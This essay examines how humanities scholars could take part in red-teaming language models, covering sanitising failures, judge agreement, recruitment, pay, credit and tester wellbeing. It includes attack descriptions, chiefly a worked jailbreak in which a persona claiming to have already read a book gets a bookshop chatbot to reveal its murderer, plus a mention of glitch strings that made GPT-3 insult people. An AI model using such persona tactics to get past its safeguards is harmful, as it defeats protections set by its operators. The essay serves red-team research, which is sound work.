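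For a historian, sanitising may be the worst of the four, because a smooth translation with the violence missing could mislead anyone who can't read the original, whereas a refusal is obvious. "G Studies" is a small example. Studies that count only refusals can't detect sanitising. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), for instance, excludes historical revisionism and selective omission because they don't show up as refusals.

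A historian could design a test of how much a model sanitises difficult documents when it summarises them. She might choose 50 documents and list ten details that any honest summary of each should keep. Someone else could then count how many of those details appear in the model's summaries. Her training would matter most in choosing the details, and a developer could reuse the lists to test every new model.

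### If readers make the meaning

In *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research*, Klein, Martin and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason to involve humanities scholars. Their first claim is that "Models make words, but people make meaning". They draw on mid-twentieth-century literary and linguistic theories in which language does more than refer to things or communicate a speaker's intention. Roland Barthes, for example, held that a text's meaning depends on the reader's interpretation rather than the author's intention. Scholars of race and gender have also argued that grammar itself can deny people their humanity.

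Suppose a museum's chatbot tells visitors that its Benin Bronzes "came to London in 1897". A fact-checker would pass the sentence, because many of the bronzes did reach London then. But "came" omits that British troops looted them that year, so a visitor from Benin City might find the sentence insulting.

If Klein and colleagues are right, a tester should worry less about whether the model "meant" anything and more about who will read the output. She would show the same answer to several kinds of reader and record who objected and why. She would also examine who acts in a sentence and what each person is called, which fact-checkers often ignore. If a developer asked for a test of "culture", she would ask whether that meant a people's way of life or the works they produce. Klein and colleagues point out that the word can mean either, and a model might describe Nigerian wedding customs tactfully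 but still misread Nigerian novels.

This theory matters much less for some harms. Whether instructions for making a poison are dangerous depends on chemistry, not on how anyone interprets them. The theory also creates a practical problem, because almost any sentence will offend some reader. Klein and colleagues deny that their view leads to relativism, but they also call meaning "impossible to map consistently", which is close to what a sceptic would say.

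### Can anyone repeat the judgement?

The sceptic objects that developers can't use judgements that vary from reader to reader. A developer needs to know whether a repair worked. If one reader finds 30 biased answers before the repair and another finds 15 after it, the model may not have improved.

Singapore's results support this complaint. Of the 829 answers that testers flagged in English, annotators accepted 408, rejected 408 and disputed 13. IMDA's report calls annotation "highly subjective", and some annotators wanted a sliding scale instead of a choice between harmful and not harmful. One tester flagged a model for suggesting that a man from the Indian state of Bihar look for a partner in cities there. The report describes this as a reasonable answer, since many Indians want a partner from the same region.

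Annotators agreed with 67% of testers' flags in regional languages, compared with 49% in English. IMDA takes this as a sign, though not proof, that models are less safe in regional languages. But the gap may come from the judges, because people proficient in each language judged the regional answers, while staff affiliated with IMDA judged the English ones. The English judges may have missed insults that a Korean or Indonesian would have seen, or the regional judges may have been more willing to accept flags by testers from their own countries. The percentages also leave out answers that nobody flagged, so they don't measure how often the models failed.

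The Nigerian study shows that judges can agree much more closely when they have written rules and worked examples. Anyanwu and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people will sometimes agree by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two judges agree on 90% of answers but would agree on 80% by chance, κ is 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or 0.5. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement. The study's κ values for harmfulness ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, and the judges gave the same label to at least 95% of the answers in each language. But these requests stated their aims openly, so the judgements were probably easier than those in Singapore.

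Agreement also doesn't guarantee that a label means what it should, because two people can consistently apply the same questionable rule. The judges labelled GPT-4o mini as understanding 50% of the requests in English and 72% in Yoruba, which is hard to believe of a model trained mostly on English. It refused 47% of the English requests, so the judges may have counted many refusals as failures to understand. They can't have done the same for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which refused 69% of the English requests but was labelled as understanding 98%. Yet κ for these labels was at least 0.70 for both models.

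### Handing the judging to a machine

Model judges are consistent too, at least on simple questions. In the study of criminal courts, three judges agreed almost perfectly on whether a model had refused, with κ of about 0.98 or higher. They agreed less on disclaimers, with κ between 0.74 and 0.80.

Model judges can do much worse when the task takes interpretation. One of the LALA questions is about a woman who asks a man in a bright shirt where he got "this number", meaning a gardener's phone number. He jokingly answers as if she meant the shirt, since "number" can also mean a striking piece of clothing. A model explained the joke by inventing a vinyl record and a song about a gardener. Qwen3 14B, a small model judge, gave this explanation full marks, even though it had the expert's answer for comparison. A larger judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, gave it zero.

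The choice of judge also affected the models' rankings. Qwen ranked GPT-OSS 120B second of the 17 models, while Sol and the human experts both ranked it eleventh. Anyone who relies on model judges for literary attacks, as the poetry study did, should therefore check that the judges can interpret the answers.

Sol did much better than Qwen. It agreed with the experts on which of two models was better in 132 of 136 pairings. But in about a fifth of cases, its average score on an individual question differed from the experts' by at least one point out of two. Some of these differences may have arisen because Sol and the experts marked separate sets of answers. A good model judge can apparently rank models well but be less reliable on single outputs, which are what red teamers usually report.

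The LALA results show that experts are still useful for writing the marking guide. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, earned 72% of the available marks from the human judges, but all 17 models scored zero when the experts asked how rewriting Hamlet's soliloquy in the style of a chatbot changed it. The results can't show how often experts agree, because each answer received only one human score.

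### From an objection to a repair

Some failures that take interpretation to recognise are easy to fix once someone has explained them. A developer can correct the Thai idiom like any other factual error, and the bookshop can tell its chatbot to write "very good" or "fairly good". Excluding difficult cases, as DEF CON's organisers did by requiring entries in English, is less helpful because the failures remain in the model.

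Historical judgement can also be made more repeatable. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that even experts find it fairly hard to tell whether a passage suits its supposed period, so hiring a historian isn't enough. *Chronologic* (2026) partly solves this with 866 questions about the years 1831 to 1930. When a question has an answer, that answer must appear word for word in a text from the period, so marking doesn't depend on anyone's sense of style. Other questions test whether a model will decline to use information that nobody had at the time. This method can't assess irony or tone.

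Counting can also test a suspicion that only an informed reader would have. Three names can go with three crimes in six ways, so a model that assigned Kok Wei, Siva and Razif to the crimes at random would produce the stereotyped arrangement one time in six. A single dialogue is therefore weak evidence of prejudice. If a tester requested 30 dialogues, each with one name from each group, chance would produce about five stereotyped arrangements. Twenty would be strong evidence of a fault, and the developer could run the same 30 requests after a repair without asking anyone to interpret the dialogues again.

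## How should people with these skills be recruited, paid, credited and protected?

Advertisements for red teamers often ask for people who can judge outputs, write attacks and report failures clearly, but someone who can spot a sly insult in Thai may be very bad at getting a model to produce one. The advertisements also vary widely in the training they ask for and the pay they offer.

### How people get in

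Some testers join a standing pool such as OpenAI's Red Teaming Network. Others get a job offer after a contest, as Joey Melo did from Pangea. Companies also recruit their own users. In *Organization Matters*, an outsourced red teamer says his firm looks for "high-quality users" and places them among the professionals to carry out disruptive attacks.

Companies also advertise for contractors and staff, and some mention humanities subjects. In a LessWrong post, *Meta is hiring for LLM red teaming position*, a recruiter for Meta's red team says the job requires a doctorate in linguistics but invites good candidates without one to get in touch about later openings. Uber's advertisement *Freelance AI Content Strategist* welcomes applicants with a degree in literature, linguistics or creative writing, among other backgrounds. Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, has looked for people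 from "psychology, acting, writing" to attack models in unconventional ways.

An advertisement doesn't always lead to a job. Mercor's *AI Red-Teamer* listing has closed, and its page now sends applicants to a standing list for data analysts, which supposedly covers the same expertise. Mercor keeps that list open even when it has no matching project. A novelist who hoped to red team probably wouldn't think a list for data analysts was meant for her.

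### What the work pays

Reinforce Labs allows the closest comparison because it has advertised several versions of one job on EchoJobs. For its *Adversarial Prompt Expert* role, the company asks applicants to use a background in linguistics or social science to find harms that automated filters miss. It wants programmers for another version and scientists for a third. Its *Multimodal Red Team Expert* role is about attacks that combine images and text.

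Claru's *Prompt Attack Researcher* (2026) lists the pay as "$3550/hr", presumably a misprint for $35–50. Trajectory Labs offered a two-month, full-time contract. Mercor's *AI Safety Red Teamer* pays the most but requires at least five years of professional experience.

| Advertiser | Background or speciality | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforce Labs | Linguistics or social science | $20–40 |
| Reinforce Labs | Attacks combining images and text | $20–40 |
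| Reinforce Labs | Python programming and experience of attacking models, with security preferred | $40–60 |
| Reinforce Labs | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear science | $40–60 |
| Claru | Security ideally, though it reports "strong hires" from journalism, law and creative writing | Probably $35–50 |
| Trajectory Labs | Information security, software engineering and research | $50–80 |
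| Mercor | A degree in computer science, journalism, psychology, biology or a related field | $70–84 |

At Reinforce Labs, the midpoint of the pay range is two-thirds higher for programmers than for linguists. The job involving images pays the same as the linguist's, so the company isn't simply paying less for the study of language. Programmers can also earn more elsewhere, so their higher pay doesn't show that they find more serious failures. Experience may affect pay more than subject does, since a journalist with five years of relevant work could earn more from Mercor than any of Reinforce Labs' programmers.

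How a company pays red teamers also affects the work they produce. Uber pays by the task, and the same arrangement led some of Anthropic's crowdworkers to reuse one sentence with small changes. A writer paid by the hour can spend an afternoon on an idea that fails and still be paid for the time.

Some experts have received no money. Gillespie and colleagues describe companies compensating outside experts with "clout, API credits, job opportunities, or bragging rights". API credits let experts use the company's models for free. A salaried professor may be able to work on those terms, but a freelance translator probably can't.

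### Degree, portfolio or trial

Recruiters can easily check a degree, but no degree certifies that someone can attack a language model. One English graduate may have spent ten years writing dialogue, while another studied the history of copyright. Meta's requirement would presumably also have excluded Valen Tagliabue, whose background is in psychology.

A portfolio shows what an applicant has done, but it can mislead. Confidentiality agreements may keep the best work out of it, anyone can copy a published attack, and a team's success doesn't show who had the idea. Portfolios also favour people who had the free time to attack models as a hobby.

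A timed trial on a test model measures the skill more directly, provided it isn't too short. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in South Korea to get chatbots to express stereotypes about universities outside Seoul. All of them had experienced this prejudice. Most struggled at first, then improved markedly after their first success. Fourteen thought 45 minutes was too short.

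They averaged 2.6 successful attacks each. If successes come at random, the chance that a tester with that average gets none or only one in 45 minutes is

e^(−2.6) × (1 + 2.6) ≈ 0.27

or 27%, so a company could easily reject a good tester. In three hours the same tester would average 10.4 successes, and would fall below half of that only about 5% of the time.

A company could give every applicant a short lesson and then a three-hour paid test, with two hours spent attacking an older model and one hour spent reading other people's conversations and explaining what was wrong with the outputs. Assessors who didn't know the applicants' degrees would count the distinct failures each applicant found and mark the explanations separately. A poet who excels at only one part of the test might then be hired for just that kind of work. At $50 an hour, testing 40 applicants would cost $6,000 in pay.

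A three-hour trial would still favour people who had practised, so the company should ask candidates about their experience and allow for it. The trial also can't show how someone will cope with months of disturbing material.

### Pairing a writer with an engineer

A skilled writer may find a failure without being able to show a developer how to reproduce it. Suppose a playwright gets the imaginary bookshop's chatbot to name the murderer by spending 12 messages posing as a forgetful old man who says he has already read the book. She knows it worked once, but not why or how often it would work again.

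An engineer can record the model's version and settings and run the conversation 50 more times. The chatbot may reply differently each time, so the playwright's next line may no longer fit, and the engineer has another model improvise the old man's lines from her notes. The attack works 15 times out of 50, compared with once for the plain question.

The pair then changes one thing at a time. The attack still works when the playwright makes the man young, but it almost stops working when she removes his claim to have read the book. They can now report a success rate, a comparison and a probable cause to the developer.

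The engineer and the playwright can also help each other after the repair. If the engineer runs the old attack 50 times without success, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. The playwright can write new characters who make the same claim in other ways. She can also write genuine customers who deserve an answer, to check whether the model wrongly refuses them.

Nobody seems to have compared pairs like this with people working alone, and a pair costs twice as much per hour. But companies already mix professions. Deng and colleagues point out that red teaming increasingly involves policy analysts and product managers, who may not know the vocabulary of attacks. An engineer could supply it faster than a course could.

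### Who gets the credit

Once the old man has become an automated test, people may forget that a playwright invented him, especially where engineers think little of prompt writing. If she designed the attack or interpreted the results in a published study, she should be one of its authors. For smaller contributions, an acknowledgement by name may be enough. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, promised everyone who contributed to their workshop's publications an acknowledgement, "if not co-authorship".

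Developers can thank red teamers by name in a system card at no cost, which gives freelancers something to show their next client. The credit would be more useful if it also described what each person did. Developers should ask before naming anyone, because someone who tested for violent extremism may not want their name online, and a scholar may worry that readers will take the credit as an endorsement of the model.

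A bounty pays for a find, but someone has to recognise the find's value. OpenAI's *Red Team Specialist Cyber* includes part-time work on the company's Safety Bug Bounty, particularly on reports that need security expertise. A report about a forged historical letter would need a historian to assess it.

Bounties for single attacks can reward imitation more than discovery. Suppose a company pays $500 for each attack that works. A folklorist discovers that the model mishandles riddles and submits one riddle attack. Someone else copies the idea and submits 20 more. The folklorist earns $500 and the imitator earns $10,000.

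The company could instead pay $5,000 for the first report of a new class of attack and $100 for each later attack that gets past the repair. Two attacks would belong to the same class if one repair stopped both. This scheme would suit writers whose main contribution is a few examples for a machine to extend. The company would need to record the date of each report, since two people can discover the same attack independently.

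### What confidentiality prevents

A confidentiality agreement can make most of this credit worthless. A translator who finds a serious failure may be unable to describe it to her next employer or even name the client. Gillespie and colleagues write that such agreements have historically kept workers from speaking up about their working conditions. Permanent staff have more job security but may not be able to refuse a red-teaming assignment.

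Developers have a good reason to keep an attack secret until they have fixed the vulnerability. They have much less reason to do so afterwards, and the risk of attack never justified keeping testers' pay or hours secret. An agreement could therefore let testers publish a finding after the fix or after a set period, leaving out details that would still help an attacker.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) suggests that testers' nondisclosure agreements may already leave out their emotional experiences, even where they cover their attacks. If so, testers from rival companies could discuss how the work affects them. But freelancers who can't afford a lawyer have little assurance of this, so their contracts should explicitly permit such discussions.

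Testers without a contract may have to break a company's terms of service to test its model, and the company could close their accounts or sue them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asks companies to make two commitments to people who test models in good faith and in the public interest. A legal safe harbour would protect them from some liability, and a technical one would protect their accounts. The most important condition is that companies shouldn't have sole discretion to decide who is acting in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had that discretion at the time.

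The proposal would help a historian who keeps triggering a filter while testing how a model handles Nazi documents. But its legal protection would cover only people who follow established practices for disclosing security weaknesses, which few historians have had to learn. Companies that want reports from historians should publish a simple form and a worked example. The proposal also wouldn't release contractors from confidentiality agreements they have already signed.

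### What the work does to people

Red teamers have to imagine harm as well as look at it. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate content, label data or red team, and interviewed 22. One red teamer described reading white supremacist blogs to learn how the writers used language, then sharing this with the team. A company that hired a linguist would probably give her a lot of this work.

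Zhang and colleagues report that the better people were at getting a model to produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. This finding comes from interviews, and only nine of the people surveyed were red teamers. Among everyone surveyed, people who worked with the content for longer stretches tended to sleep worse (correlation 0.43), though the work may not have been the cause.

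The red teamers typically spent an hour and a half a day on such content without a break, and 15 hours a week in all. Claru schedules sessions of three to four hours, and most of its testers do three to five a week. It encourages breaks between sessions, but breaks within them might help more.

Kim's study measured participants' distress and self-esteem before and after red teaming. Distress rose sharply, with an effect size of 1.08 (researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large). Self-esteem didn't change significantly, but participants came away thinking that other people viewed their group less favorably. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Participants also said that protecting people like themselves gave them a greater sense of agency.

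The correlations Kim and colleagues report don't quite support the tension they see between success at the task and wellbeing. Frustration was associated with worse mood, and greater effort was associated with lower self-esteem. But they report no correlation between the number of successful attacks and distress, so participants who failed may have suffered as much as those who succeeded.

Typing to a machine can upset people. Pendse and colleagues cite a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which people gave electric shocks to a learner they knew wasn't real. They showed physical signs of stress even when they communicated with the learner only by text, though less than when they could see and hear her. *I've Seen Enough* (2025), which used clinical interviews to study content moderators, warns that similar harm could emerge in red teaming unless employers design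 the work to prevent it.

### Protections that people have tried

To protect participants, Kim's team used the recruitment notice to warn people about the content and excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. Participants could stop at any time and still receive full pay, and one finished ten minutes early. After the task, they had a break with a breathing exercise, then an interview and a debriefing, with details of free counselling.

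Distress rose anyway, but this doesn't show that the precautions failed, because the researchers took their second measurements before the break and the debriefing and had no comparison group without precautions. Employers should hesitate to copy the screening, which could exclude people from work because of their medical history. Employers could instead describe the material honestly and let applicants rule out certain topics. People interviewed for *AURA* asked for clearer warnings, and one suggested asking new workers what they were comfortable with and offering other assignments.

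Prepared prompts can help too. One red teamer told Zhang and colleagues it was reassuring to think "okay, I didn't come up with this." A novelist hired to invent attacks can't have that reassurance, but she can distance herself from the attacker by writing in the third person. Deng and colleagues suggest this might reduce the strain on testers, after some of theirs found the first person uncomfortable.

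Actors have been separating themselves from their roles for much longer than red teamers. They use "de-roling" to remind themselves who they are apart from a character, and debriefing to discuss with others how the part felt. Pendse and colleagues propose that red teamers keep separate computer profiles or chat applications for attacks. They also recommend varied assignments, which are meant to protect social workers from fatigue, and a professional body like the American actors' union, which could bargain for debriefing time and health insurance. They report no trial of these ideas among red teamers. Still, theatre people might be worth hiring to train testers even if they found no unusual failures themselves.

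Offering therapy, the most obvious protection, isn't enough. All nine red teamers in Zhang's survey had access to professional support, but only five had used it. One interviewee called the sessions a waste because they excluded problems from outside work. Gillespie and colleagues warn organisers not to conclude that an event was safe just because nobody used the on-call therapists. People may not seek help because they fear for their jobs or don't recognise that they need it.

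Red teaming also exposes people recruited for their experience of prejudice to abuse aimed at their own group. In Weidinger's study, a tester's background mattered more for judging abuse than for provoking it, so outsiders could write most of the attacks, and members of the targeted group could judge a limited sample of the outputs.

### Critique on the payroll

Some scholars may object to red teaming even if they are paid well and have access to a good therapist. The fullest discussion is in *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team*, which Tyler Shoemaker of Texas A&M University wrote in March 2024. He thinks literary scholars must engage with research into how language models work, and he suggests the red team as one place to do it. But he expects this to involve "ideological struggle, if not outright complicity".

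Shoemaker wants scholars of language involved because engineers mostly interpret a model in order to correct it. He gives the example of two researchers who found odd strings of text, some of them usernames, that made GPT-3 insult people or talk nonsense. In the online debate that followed, some people questioned the usual picture of a model's vocabulary as a kind of space where words with similar meanings lie close together. Shoemaker thinks scholars of language would be well placed to find better metaphors for what the model does, though a developer who only wanted to stop the insults would not need those metaphors.

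Shoemaker's unease is partly political. The debate took place on LessWrong, whose ideology he rejects, and he sees considerable overlap between the people who post there and AI companies' researchers. He also worries that if a scholar publishes an example of a model misreading a text, a company can use it to train the next model. He calls this "critique on the payroll", but doubts whether anyone will pay for it.

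An incident in *Organization Matters* shows how a company can use a finding for its own purposes. An outsourced red teamer described getting a model to invent weather disasters in entertaining detail. The managers first thought the results might work as social media promotion. Later they angrily ordered an end to the attacks because, he said, they wanted the defenders to win.

Writers also have reason to resent how companies build their models. Lauren Goodlad told UC Press that companies have mostly taken their training data without consent, compensation or credit, and that they rely on workers in poorer countries who are often exploited. A company might offer a novelist $30 an hour to repair a model that it had trained on her books.

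There is still a strong case for taking part. A Yoruba speaker is safer if a model refuses to help people harass her, even if the company profits from the fix. Companies can use scholars' published criticism in their products anyway, so staying away mainly gives scholars less say over which failures count. Shoemaker accepts much of this, though he gives "no guarantees" that a team of literary scholars would do better.

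A contract could answer several of the objections:

| Worry | Term that would help |
|---|---|
| The scholar repairs a product for nothing | Pay for the trial, the testing and any later reuse of her examples |
| The company wants only the repair | A right to publish her interpretation after the repair or a fixed date |
| Managers bury the finding | A written reply explaining what the company changed, or why it changed nothing |
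| Her name makes the release look respectable | No use of her name without consent, and a right to disagree in public |
| The work requires her to write things she finds intolerable | A right to refuse topics without losing other work |

The right to publish matters most to Shoemaker's argument, because it would let a scholar ask what a failure reveals about language as well as how to stop it. Companies may resist granting this right, and a single freelancer has little power to insist on it. A professional body or a university could negotiate standard terms for many people at once.

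No contract would satisfy someone who thinks the company shouldn't be building the model. She could test models for a university or a public body instead and choose her own questions, but the company could still use her published findings to improve its product.
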